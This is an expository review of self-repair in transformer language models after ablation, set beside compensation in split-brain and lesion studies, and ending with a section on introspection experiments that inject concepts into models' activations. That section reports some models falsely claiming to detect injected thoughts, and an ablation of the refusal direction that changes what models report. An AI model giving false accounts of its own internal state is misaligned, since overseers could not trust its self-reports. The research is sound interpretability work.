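Most of what researchers know about backup heads comes from GPT-2 small. Larger models also repair themselves, but on the Mary and John task they can recover much less of the lost performance. Gupta and colleagues measured this in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They were interested in compression, since a small model may tolerate damaged weights partly because the rest of the network compensates.

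### Accounting for the loss

Gupta and colleagues ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and divided what happened to the margin into five quantities:

harm = deficit − release − backup response − normalization

The deficit is the direct contribution lost by ablating the heads. Release is how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract than before. The backup response is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers. Normalization is the remaining change, which comes from the final normalization step. Harm is the net fall in the margin, so total self-repair is the deficit minus the harm.

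The equation always balances because the normalization term is defined as the remainder after the other terms. It shows where repair occurs but not why. Any of the three repair terms can be negative, in which case it adds to the harm from ablation.

A fair comparison needs the same deficit in every model. Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads removes about 1.3 logits in one Pythia model and 3.7 in another, so Gupta and colleagues ablated more and more heads in each model and interpolated to a deficit of 0.5 logits. Their figures imply roughly this breakdown:

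| Logits | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Release | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Backup response and normalization | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Harm | −0.05 | 0.38 |

The small model restored about 0.55 logits, so its margin ended slightly higher than before the ablation. The large model restored only about 0.12, so its margin fell by about 0.38. Both started with a margin of about 4.3 logits, so the correct name's logit stayed well above the wrong name's in both models.

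### Less suppression to release

Much of the difference comes from copy suppression. The copy-suppression heads subtract about 1.1 logits (25% of the margin) in the intact 410M model, but 0.2 logits (5%) in the 12B model. Even if the 12B heads stopped subtracting anything, they could restore less than half of a 0.5-logit deficit.

These figures depend on which heads count as copy-suppression heads. Gupta and colleagues used the two heads in each model that scored highest on tests of the weights, regardless of how many heads the model had. If a larger model spreads suppression over more heads, any drop in suppression by the other heads would be counted as part of the backup response.

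Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, also studied this task in Pythia, but found copy-suppression heads that favor the correct answer. The model already strongly predicts both names when these heads act, and the heads mainly lower the score of the repeated name, "John". The two findings are compatible because Tigges and colleagues selected only heads whose ablation reduced the margin, which excludes any head that works against "Mary".

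### Backup heads in the largest models

Gupta and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 2,000 new prompts with a larger deficit of about 0.8 logits. This time they separated the response of the attention heads from that of the MLP layers:

| Model | Deficit | Release | Attention | MLP | Normalization | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
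| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

After release, the 410M model was still missing 0.21 logits, and its attention heads restored 80% of that. The largest model, at 12B, was still missing 0.78 logits, and its attention heads restored 9%. The 1B model is a better comparison for the 12B model because its gap was closer in size, at 0.84 logits. Its attention heads restored more than the whole gap.

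The table also shows that most of the change in repair falls between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, so repair did not decline steadily with size. The three smaller models recovered everything they had lost, while the three larger ones lost between 54% and 68% of the deficit.

A small net response can mean that few heads respond, or that helpful and harmful responses cancel. To find out whether the helpful ones still mattered, Gupta and colleagues chose the smallest set of heads that supplied 90% of the positive response and froze them at their intact-run outputs. In a further test they froze the copy-suppression heads as well:

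| Harm in logits | Nothing frozen | Backups frozen | Backups and copy-suppression heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Freezing the backups at 12B increased the harm by 0.30 logits, although the net attention response there was only 0.07. The largest model therefore still has backup heads that protect the answer. The chosen set contains 34 of them, compared with one at 1B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a response spread over so many heads may include changes that cancel one another, but they have not tested this.

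With both groups frozen, the harm in the three largest models exceeded the deficit. At 12B, the ablated heads had contributed 0.85 logits, but the margin fell by 1.02. By the accounting identity, the components still free to respond must have lowered the margin by the other 0.17 logits. This is downstream breakage, which the backups and the copy-suppression heads normally mask.

In the 1B model, attention heads restored 1.11 logits, almost all from one backup head, yet freezing that head did only 0.10 logits of harm. Freezing the copy-suppression heads too raised the harm to 0.82 logits, slightly more than the whole deficit. A plausible explanation is that the backup head normally restores the prediction of "Mary", so the copy-suppression heads keep opposing it. When the backup head is frozen, that prediction would stay weak and the copy-suppression heads would oppose it less. If so, one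 kind of repair can replace another, and an experimenter who freezes only one kind will underestimate how much it contributes.

### Cutting a path instead of removing the heads

Gupta and colleagues also tested what the responding heads react to. Ablating the retrieval heads removes their output from the input of every later component, whereas a path cut removes it only from the input of selected later heads.

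The backup heads contributed more after the full ablation, but after the path cut their contribution barely changed or fell slightly. They therefore seem to react to some wider change that reaches them through other components. The copy-suppression heads subtracted less after the path cut, so they seem to react directly to the name that the retrieval heads write.

If an experimenter ablated only the direct connection from a retrieval head to a backup head, the backup head would look unresponsive, even though it responds when the retrieval head itself is ablated.

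### Other models and other kinds of damage

OPT, a separate family of language models, showed part of the same pattern. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, the share left after release rose across four models from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. In the largest, slightly more than the whole deficit remained, so the copy-suppression heads had increased it. These results measure release alone, and other components can still reduce the final harm. When Gupta and colleagues ablated growing numbers of retrieval heads, both the smallest and the largest OPT model still repaired a substantial part of the loss.

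Storing the retrieval heads' weights at low precision produced a clearer trend in final harm across model sizes than ablating the heads did. The share of the deficit that reached the output rose from 0.41 in the smallest OPT model to 0.98 in the largest, and from 0.55 to 0.91 in Pythia, with some variation in between. The deficits differed between models, because two of the Pythia models never reached 0.5 logits. Pruning half of all heads at random produced no steady trend with model size.

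### Why the 70% figure is not comparable

McGrath and colleagues reported that a 7B Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss. Pythia-6.9B, which is almost the same size, restored 32% in the 0.8-logit comparison, but the two percentages measure different things.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers on factual prompts, while Gupta and colleagues ablated selected heads on sentences with two names. The 70% figure also covers only the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. It comes from the slope of a line fitted across prompts, whereas the 32% figure is a ratio of averages.

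The studies also used different scores. McGrath and colleagues tracked the logit of the top token relative to the vocabulary average, while Gupta and colleagues tracked the margin between two names. A component that raises both names equally increases the first score but not the second, so repair that restores names in general would count only in the McGrath study. Comparing the 70% with the Pythia results can't show whether Chinchilla repairs itself better.

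Self-repair also occurs in larger models. Rushing and Nanda found it in Llama-7B on ordinary text, and Ahmad and colleagues found compensating responses in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. How much of the loss a model recovers seems to vary, but the evidence that larger models recover less comes mainly from one task.

### Dropout and "natural dropout"

A model in normal use never loses an attention head, so it is unclear why training would produce components that compensate for a missing one. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, since a network trained with parts randomly switched off would benefit from having substitutes.

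McGrath and colleagues say that self-repair in Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, disproves the hypothesis that dropout causes self-repair. Self-repair evidently does not require dropout, but dropout might still strengthen it in models such as GPT-2. Testing this would require pairs of models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

McGrath and colleagues offer another explanation for self-repair, as a conjecture. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and some steps may break a working component. This "natural dropout" would favour networks that can survive such failures, even if the ability has no use after training. They also mention superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as a possible alternative.

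Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, offer some support for natural dropout. Tigges and colleagues tracked Pythia models over 300 billion training tokens and found that individual heads sometimes lost their roles. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model's performance stayed stable.

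Tigges and colleagues consider it plausible that self-repair contributes to this stability, but they did not test it. Training can also redistribute roles by changing the weights, which is not self-repair. It is also unclear whether head 4.6 failed before other heads learned its job, or whether they learned it first and made head 4.6 unnecessary. An experimenter could ablate head 4.6 in a checkpoint from just before it lost its role. If the heads that later replaced it already responded to the ablation, self-repair could have kept performance stable during the change.

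### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda prefer to explain repair as a side effect of how the model normally works. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, many layers reduce the remaining error in an estimate of the answer held in the residual stream. They describe backup name movers as one example, in which a later head copies the name if no earlier head has done so.

The hypothesis fits the finding that models build up their answers gradually and can be fairly accurate without their last layer. Rushing and Nanda found further evidence by adding a head's output to that head's own input and running the model again. The more of its own output they added for head 21.1 of GPT-2 medium, the less the head contributed. Such a head may be responding to a signal in its input that what it would add is already there.

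Other heads did the opposite and contributed more when they received their own output. The linear law of Ahmad and colleagues would also predict a drop in proportion to the input for a component with a negative slope, whether or not its output marks a task as finished.

Cutting the direct path from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not make the backup heads respond. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which a "done" signal sent directly from the retrieval heads suppresses the backup heads. Any such signal must reach them through other components.

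Rushing and Nanda list evidence against their own hypothesis. Some circuits have several stages that depend on one another, such as the S-inhibition heads that influence the name movers, and a later layer cannot easily redo an early stage. They also cite the apparent lack of repair for previous-token and induction heads. The evidence from induction heads now looks weaker, because GPT-2 large kept copying after Wang removed the clearest ones. However, other heads may already have been doing some of the copying before the removal.

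### Correcting an overshoot

Gupta and colleagues propose an explanation that would also account for the effect of size. They applied the final normalization and output weights to the residual stream after each layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. The average margin rose above its final value and then fell in the four smaller Pythia models, but was highest at the output in the 6.9B and 12B models.

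They suggest that small models overshoot the answer and correct it with later suppression, while large models form the answer more precisely and need less correction. If an ablation reduced the overshoot, the suppression heads would have less to correct and would suppress less, as part of the model's normal operation.

To test this, they examined ten checkpoints from each of four models. The strength of copy suppression broadly tracked the size of the overshoot. This fits the hypothesis, but some third change during training could cause both. Researchers would need to alter the overshoot or the suppression during training to find out whether one causes the other.

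The overshoot also depends on the score used. When Gupta and colleagues compared "Mary" with the average of all other tokens instead of with "John", the average curves peaked at the final layer in all six models. So in the small models, the overshoot is in the score for "Mary" relative to "John", not in the score for "Mary" in general. The hypothesis concerns suppression, so it does not explain why the backup heads respond.

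### Repair without a purpose

Some self-repair, such as rescaling by the final normalization, may need no separate explanation. An ablation can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that other apparent repairs may also be artifacts of such states.

The cancellation that Patrawala and colleagues found between adjacent layers may be a similar case. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) traces it to neurons that are nominally off but still produce slightly negative outputs. The paper also reports that the cancellation is weaker for what the previous layer has just written than for its output at another token, which is hard to reconcile with targeted correction.

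Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers without MLP layers on intact number sequences. When 40% of the numbers were then corrupted, the ten-layer model still gave the right continuation half the time. A model can apparently learn to tolerate damaged inputs that it never encountered in training, which indirectly weakens the case that self-repair requires dropout or something like it.

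But a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8 shows its rule at every step, so the rule can still be inferred from the intact numbers. Losing an internal component is a different problem, and Garg and Beck treat it separately. Ahmad and colleagues don't establish what causes compensation, but they do narrow down when it arises. They found the same responses in the base versions of their four models, so instruction tuning cannot be the source.

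### Predicting a large model from a small one

Tigges and colleagues give some reason for optimism about studying small models. In Pythia models of different sizes, name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, and the models solved the name task in broadly the same steps. Larger models tended to use more components, with a correlation of 0.72 between model size and circuit size on this task. However, limited compute kept the circuit analysis to models of at most 2.8 billion parameters, so it covers only the low end of the size range where Gupta and colleagues found weak repair. Models that follow the same steps can also respond differently when a component is missing.

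The effect of size may not have the same direction in every case. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help Pythia models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They selected heads whose attention to the informative word changed during training in step with the model's performance. Ablating these heads did more damage in the 14M model than in the 410M model.

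That could mean that the larger model repaired more of the loss, or that more of its heads were already doing the job, since Rivière and Trott found more candidates in that model and did not measure how the remaining heads responded. The result does not contradict the decline that Gupta and colleagues found, because the smallest model they tested is the larger of these two.

Comparing finished models cannot isolate size as the cause of differences in self-repair. Larger Pythia models also have different numbers of layers and heads. All were trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 730 tokens per parameter at 410M and 25 at 12B. The larger models may repair less because they are larger, or because they were trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

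The sharp change between 1.4B and 2.8B could also come from chance differences between training runs. Gupta and colleagues tested one run of each size, and their error estimates cover variation between prompts, not between runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compared versions of Pythia-14M that started from different random weights, and found that heads attending to the preceding token emerged at similar points in training. A similar comparison for self-repair would show whether the sharp change is typical.

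A harmless lesion in a small model is weak evidence that the equivalent lesion will be harmless in a large one. An experimenter working only with Pythia-410M could remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution, see the margin rise slightly and conclude that the loss does not impair the task. In Pythia-12B, the margin would fall by about three quarters of the amount removed. Nor does a large drop in the margin show that a large model has no backups. The net attention response in Pythia-12B was close to zero, and only freezing the responding heads revealed how much they were offsetting the loss.

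## Compensation after brain lesions and split-brain surgery

Long before transformers existed, neuroscientists had to tell cut connections from rerouted ones in split-brain patients, whose corpus callosum had been cut in an operation called a callosotomy. Each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual scene and controls the opposite hand, and in most people the left hemisphere also controls speech. In experiments in the 1960s, Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues flashed a picture to the left of where the patient was looking, so that it went only to the right hemisphere. The patient could pick out the matching object with the left hand but reported seeing nothing, because the information did not reach speech. Another patient drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and could not explain why.

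In *Split-Brain* (2020), a review by researchers from both sides of the current dispute, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues note that patients report feeling unchanged by the operation. The deficit appeared only when experimenters confined the input to one hemisphere and required a response from the other.

### Ways across without a corpus callosum

A callosotomy leaves many connections below the cortex intact. Some of them serve the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that receives visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. Such routes could explain why every patient tested so far can detect a stimulus anywhere in the visual field and indicate its location with either hand or in words. De Haan and colleagues suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw.

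Whether information crosses between the hemispheres depends on its content. Patients can usually judge whether two line segments on opposite sides of the visual field would join up if extended, and whether two dots flashed in turn on opposite sides look like a single moving dot. But most cannot say whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same. In one experiment that de Haan and colleagues describe, patients identified letters on either side with either hand, yet mostly failed to compare the same letters across the two sides.

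Information can seem to cross between the hemispheres when it has not. Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, so a hand may respond to a picture that only that hemisphere received. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, describe a test of this with a patient known as J.W. When one hemisphere received "bow" and the other "arrow", his left hand drew a bow and arrow. When the words were "hot" and "dog", it drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, never a hot dog. Each hemisphere had apparently added its own word to the drawing. The first pair of words could not reveal this, because a drawing of a bow and arrow looks the same whether or not the two meanings were combined.

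Information can also travel outside the brain. In cross-cueing, one hemisphere detects the other's outward behaviour, such as a tiny movement of the eyes or face. Another patient, L.B., could name numbers from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, but he took steadily longer to respond as the numbers got larger. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out". A signal to stop counting at the right moment is enough to identify one of eight known numbers, so his left hemisphere did not need an image of the digit. Volz and colleagues caution that the signal could have been a slight muscle movement or could have crossed below the cortex.

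### Unified responses in two patients

The classic account predicts that a patient's success depends on whether the hemisphere that received a stimulus also controls the response. Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested this with two patients whose scans had confirmed a complete callosotomy. Jarrett (2017), in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks*, describes five experiments in which the patients had to locate, identify or compare shapes and pictures on a screen, answering by pointing or speaking.

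The patients always knew whether a stimulus was present. They also did far better than chance at recognizing its location, orientation and identity anywhere in the visual field, whether they responded with the left hand, the right hand or speech. The same was true on trials where they were highly confident. But they could not compare stimuli between the two halves of the visual field. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation had split visual perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

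One patient's results suggest that the hemispheres still processed the stimuli separately. The patient matched pictures to other pictures better when they appeared on the left, and matched them to words better when they appeared on the right, regardless of how the patient responded. The type of processing therefore depended on which hemisphere received the picture, but the result was somehow available to either hand and to speech.

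Volz and colleagues replied that subcortical transfer, control of the hand on the same side and cross-cueing could each produce such results without unified control. They expected location to be easy to cue and identity to be hard, since a glance can indicate where something is but not what it is. They saw this pattern in one of the experiments, where the patient could report location but not identity when the stimulus and the response involved different hemispheres. Control of the same-side hand cannot explain how patients in other experiments accurately described things on the left in words. For those experiments, Volz and colleagues pointed out that cueing is possible whenever a patient chooses from a few known answers. They added that Pinto and colleagues had not reported reaction times, which had exposed cueing in L.B. and might have done so here.

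The available reaction times showed no delay. In *Cross-cueing cannot explain unified control in split-brain patients* (2017), Pinto and colleagues argued that cueing would have to be almost as fast as processing within one hemisphere, because the patients located stimuli about equally quickly with either hand. Volz and colleagues replied that the patients had had years to practise. So although a delay is good evidence of an indirect route, its absence doesn't rule out a well-practised cue. Volz and colleagues recommended recording eye movements, muscle activity and brain activity during the tests.

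They also cited evidence of separation that does not depend on a deficit. In one study, patients found a target in a visual display about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides as when it was all on one side. People with an intact corpus callosum gained nothing from the division. The simplest explanation is that each of the patients' hemispheres searched its own half at the same time.

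De Haan and colleagues, who include Pinto, Hillyard and Volz, agreed two years later that the evidence could not settle whether such a patient has one mind, two minds, or something in between, as some philosophers have proposed. They suggested asking patients to choose freely among four options, indicating each by imagining something different, and using a brain scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere. Because the patients would not speak or move, hand control and visible cues could not make the two choices agree.

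### One centimetre of spared fibres

A patient known as BT had a callosotomy that left only about a centimetre of the splenium, the rear end of the corpus callosum. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, reports that the surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, compared BT with three patients who had no callosal fibres left. The researchers expected BT to transfer visual information and little else between the hemispheres, because the splenium mainly links visual areas.

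In each pair of rows below, the first task could be done within one hemisphere, while the second required information to cross:

| Correct responses | BT (partial) | NR (complete) | TJ (complete) | LJ (complete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting fingers seen on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | no data |
| Counting fingers seen on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | no data |
| Locating a touch with the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
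| Locating a touch with the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

BT showed no sign of disconnection, even on the touch tasks. TJ insisted that she felt nothing when an object was in her left hand, so the experimenters stopped after one attempt. But when they touched that hand, she could indicate the correct spot with the same hand. This task, which stayed within one hemisphere, showed that the sensation was intact and only her spoken report failed to reflect it.

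There are few trials, and the statistical analysis can miss partial transfer between the hemispheres. Bekir and colleagues treat NR's three correct names for objects in the left hand as consistent with guessing, because they set the chance of a correct guess at one in five. If NR did not know which five objects to expect, guessing would rarely have produced three correct names, and some information may have crossed.

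In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues measured functional connectivity in the same group of patients. Functional connectivity is how closely the activity of two brain regions rises and falls together. Patients with some callosal fibres left, including the one with only a centimetre, kept widespread connectivity between the hemispheres. This connectivity broke down across much of the brain only after complete callosotomy.

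The obvious explanation is rerouting through the remaining fibres, and Fernandez reports that the researchers found signs of "unusual routing" from the front of the brain to the back, where information could cross. But functional connectivity is a correlation, so it does not show which path a signal took or whether a particular piece of information arrived. Two regions can also vary together because a third drives both.

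It is also unclear whether BT's brain had to reorganize at all. Bekir and colleagues first tested him almost six years after surgery and have no earlier results, so the remaining centimetre might have been enough from the start. They favour reorganization because other patients with only the splenium left had failed some tests two to six months after surgery, but those patients may have kept fewer fibres. Skinner, Volz and colleagues have since recorded electrical brain activity before and after surgery, which is the kind of comparison needed to tell the two explanations apart.

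All four patients had intact connections below the cortex, but only BT passed every test, which suggests to Bekir and colleagues that the splenium made the difference. The subcortical routes may still carry more information in some patients than in others. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* describes a patient who could match shapes across the two sides decades after surgeons had cut the connections between the hemispheres, and whose visual areas still showed coordinated activity. Time since surgery might also matter, since the three complete callosotomy patients took their tests six months to three years after surgery, whereas the two in the Pinto study took theirs many years after. Neuroskeptic notes in *Split Brain, Undivided Consciousness* that Pinto and colleagues acknowledged their patients might have developed new ways to exchange information.

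### People born without a corpus callosum

People born without a corpus callosum, a condition called callosal agenesis, often pass the tests that callosotomy patients fail. This suggests that a developing brain can build or strengthen other routes between the hemispheres. *Interhemispheric Connections between the Primary Visual Cortical Areas via the Anterior Commissure* (Van Meer, Houtman et al., 2016) describes one such route. In people with agenesis, the anterior commissure, a much smaller bundle than the corpus callosum, links the primary visual areas of the two hemispheres.

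*Corpus callosum dysgenesis causes novel patterns of structural and functional brain connectivity* compares 11 people whose corpus callosum had developed abnormally with healthy controls. The five with agenesis had very few fibres between the hemispheres, but the same functional connectivity between corresponding regions as the controls. The other six had some of the usual connection through an underdeveloped corpus callosum, yet both their fibres and their functional connectivity followed abnormal patterns.

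Behaviour learned with one arm can also transfer to the other. In *Interlimb Transfer of Reach Adaptation Does Not Require an Intact Corpus Callosum*, people learned to reach accurately with one arm while a prism shifted what they saw, then were tested with the other arm. The learning carried over in every patient with callosal agenesis or extensive damage to the middle of the corpus callosum, and the amount did not differ significantly from that in matched controls.

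The compensation has limits. *The Role of Corpus Callosum Development in Functional Connectivity and Cognitive Processing* reports that people with agenesis have weaker coupling within and between hemispheres in brain rhythms of 8 to 12 cycles per second. Those with weaker coupling in certain regions also tended to do worse on tests of verbal speed and executive function (skills such as planning). A route may carry enough information to pass a transfer test and still work less well than the usual one.

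### Sudden silencing and permanent removal

The results of other lesion experiments also depend on when researchers test the animal. Acutely silencing a motor or sensory area can badly disrupt a behaviour, even though animals that have permanently lost the same area show no deficit or recover within days. A permanent loss should be at least as harmful as a temporary one, so the disruption from acute silencing cannot be a simple measure of what the area contributes.

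*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) explained one such case in songbirds. According to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, silencing one forebrain region disturbed activity in another region downstream, and that disturbance caused the behavioural deficit. The behaviour recovered once the downstream region had readjusted its activity.

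Diaschisis is the disruption of an intact brain region by damage to another region it depended on. It can make the damaged region look essential to a behaviour that other regions can produce without it. Testing only after recovery can make the damaged region look less important than it was, because another region may have taken over some of its function by then.

This second possibility often rests on degeneracy, the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function. Unlike identical spares, these parts can differ in their other roles. *Methods matter* gives the example of rapid eye movements in primates. Electrically stimulating either the superior colliculus or the frontal eye field, an area at the front of the cortex, quickly triggers such a movement. Permanently removing one of them causes only a temporary deficit, while removing both causes a lasting one. Removing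 either alone and waiting would therefore suggest that neither is necessary, and ablating attention heads one at a time can mislead in the same way.

Behavior can recover slowly even while the damage persists. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons that zebra finches rely on for singing. The birds' songs were severely disturbed for about two months and then returned to normal, although the neurons stayed silent and brain activity had only partly recovered. Conclusions about how much singing depends on these neurons would therefore have been very different if the birds had been tested only in the first month rather than the third.

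### What carries over to transformers

Spared routes matter in transformers just as they do in brains. BT passed every transfer test even though his surgeon had cut nearly all of his corpus callosum. GPT-2 large kept almost all of its ability to copy text after Wang removed its five clearest induction heads. The share of the connection lost did not predict the share of function lost in either case. *What can we learn from inactivation studies* similarly warns that a spared portion of the auditory cortex can be enough to support a behaviour, making the whole area look less important than it is.

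Transformer researchers also need to track specific content. In callosotomy patients, an object's location may cross between the hemispheres when its identity does not, so whether the hemispheres "communicate" is too crude a question. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small likewise carry both a repeated name and its position, and a model could lose one and keep the other. An average score or a correlation between components could miss this. The "hot dog" test worked because the answer would have looked different if the hemispheres had actually combined the two words.

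Cross-cueing has no counterpart within a single forward pass, because the model's output does not return as input during that pass. When a model generates text, however, it does take its own earlier words as input.

A brain can keep changing for years after an injury, whereas a transformer's response to an ablation is complete within one forward pass. Retraining a damaged model is the closest parallel to a patient's recovery, and training a model without the component from the start is the closest to being born without a brain structure (agenesis).

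Brains can also respond at once. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment that silenced the 6% of cells in one part of the hippocampus that had been active where the animals received cocaine. A different group of previously quiet cells immediately became active. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* reports that in monkeys, neuronal activity changed in both hemispheres as soon as silencing the motor cortex impaired movement. Sudden silencing is therefore a better model for ablation than an old injury, and the songbird result is the more relevant warning.

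The downstream disturbance in a songbird fades within days, but if an ablation makes a later component in a transformer malfunction by giving it unfamiliar input, that component will malfunction in the same way on every run. The experimenter therefore can't learn by waiting whether the missing component was essential or its absence merely disrupted another one. They have to try a different replacement for its output, such as the least harmful constant that Li and Janson searched for.

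## Ablation studies of a model's reports about itself

In the split-brain tests, experimenters could tell when a patient's report had failed because they knew what each hemisphere had received. Researchers can do the same with a language model by putting a known state into its residual stream and then asking the model about it. Several recent studies then ablated the components that produce the answer, but they differ in how well they guard against self-repair.

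### Planting a concept and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine Claude models with concept injection. Lindsey recorded a model's residual stream just before the model answered "Tell me about dust", then subtracted the average for the same request about other words. The difference is a concept vector for dust. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its residual stream at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

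A report counted as correct only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model reads its own output. In one trial the model denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and only then reported an injected thought. This resembles cross-cueing in split-brain patients.

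Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength, and the other seven models did worse. None of the nine claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. Some variants trained to refuse less often made such false claims. Base models, which are not trained as assistants, succeeded no more often than their rate of false claims would predict. Anthropic has since released more capable models, so these rates may be out of date.

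An injected concept sometimes affected a model's answer even when the model failed to report it. After an injection of "ocean", one model answered that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm.

A "yes" can also be misleading. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say "yes" more often. But small models failed a similar check in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026). Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection pushed them towards "yes" almost equally on the introspection question and on a factual question whose answer was no. For those models, a detection rate is therefore weak evidence of introspection.

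### A missing report with the state still present

Lindsey did not look for the components behind the reports. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, checked whether the information needed for a report was present when the report failed, but did not trace a circuit either. Ferrara altered part of the computation in eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, then asked each model whether anything had changed. Ferrara also did matched runs without the alteration.

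The models' answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones no better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.5007. But a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, distinguished them with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. The probe made no errors at the last layer before the answer. Ferrara also tested a model trained to report such changes, and it reported new ones almost perfectly, so the test can detect a correct report.

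One model, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it stated lower confidence after an intervention (AUC 0.647). An experimenter who recorded only the answer would have concluded that no information about the intervention reached the output.

Ferrara cites the Hydra effect as a complication because it can leave the output almost unchanged after a large internal change. If the model then reports no change, it may be failing to introspect, or later layers may have undone most of the change before the answer formed. The probe still detected a trace of the change at the last layer, which counts against the second explanation, but a probe can detect a trace that the model never uses.

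### Features that hold back a "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the components behind successful reports in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and measured detection and identification separately. Detection means the model claims to notice an injected thought. To test identification, they started the model's answer with a claim of detection and let the model name the concept.

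They analysed MLP layers in terms of features, recurring patterns of activity identified by a separately trained approximation of the layer. Gate features are active by default and push the answer towards "No". Evidence carriers, which number in the hundreds of thousands, respond to injected concepts and suppress the gates. So the model answers "Yes" partly because the gates push less towards "No", much as in release.

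The researchers first mean-ablated whole attention or MLP layers one at a time, using averages from runs without an injection. Ablating an attention layer barely affected detection. Ablating the MLP in layer 45 caused the largest drop in detection, from 39.0% to 24.2%.

They then ablated gate features together, working down a list of 200 candidates and restoring each feature to its value in a run without an injection, which switches the gates back on. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, while forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%. The model could often still name the concept, so the ablation had mainly removed the report that something had been injected. This is also evidence that the ablation did not cause general damage, although it does not cover abilities beyond this task.

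Macar and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, copying gate values from runs with an injected concept into runs without one. The model then claimed to detect a thought in up to 25.1% of trials.

Another ablation, which removed the direction in the residual stream that drives refusals, raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at a weaker injection strength, while false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. So in many of the original failures, the model had a state that it could have reported. Macar and colleagues suggest that the ablation may also have opened channels of evidence that the intact model does not use. This would be a form of rerouting, but they have not shown that it happened.

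Self-repair leaves the size of these effects uncertain. When the researchers ablated evidence carriers, they measured the main gate, a later component, and found that its activity roughly doubled. But ablating the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly, and the researchers did not freeze other components to find out why. When they ablated layer 45, the later layers, some of which also contain gates, could still respond. The remaining detections could come from paths that were already active or from compensation. After the researchers ablated the gates, the concept was still available for identification, but it is unclear whether the model used the same route as before.

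### Gate heads and router heads

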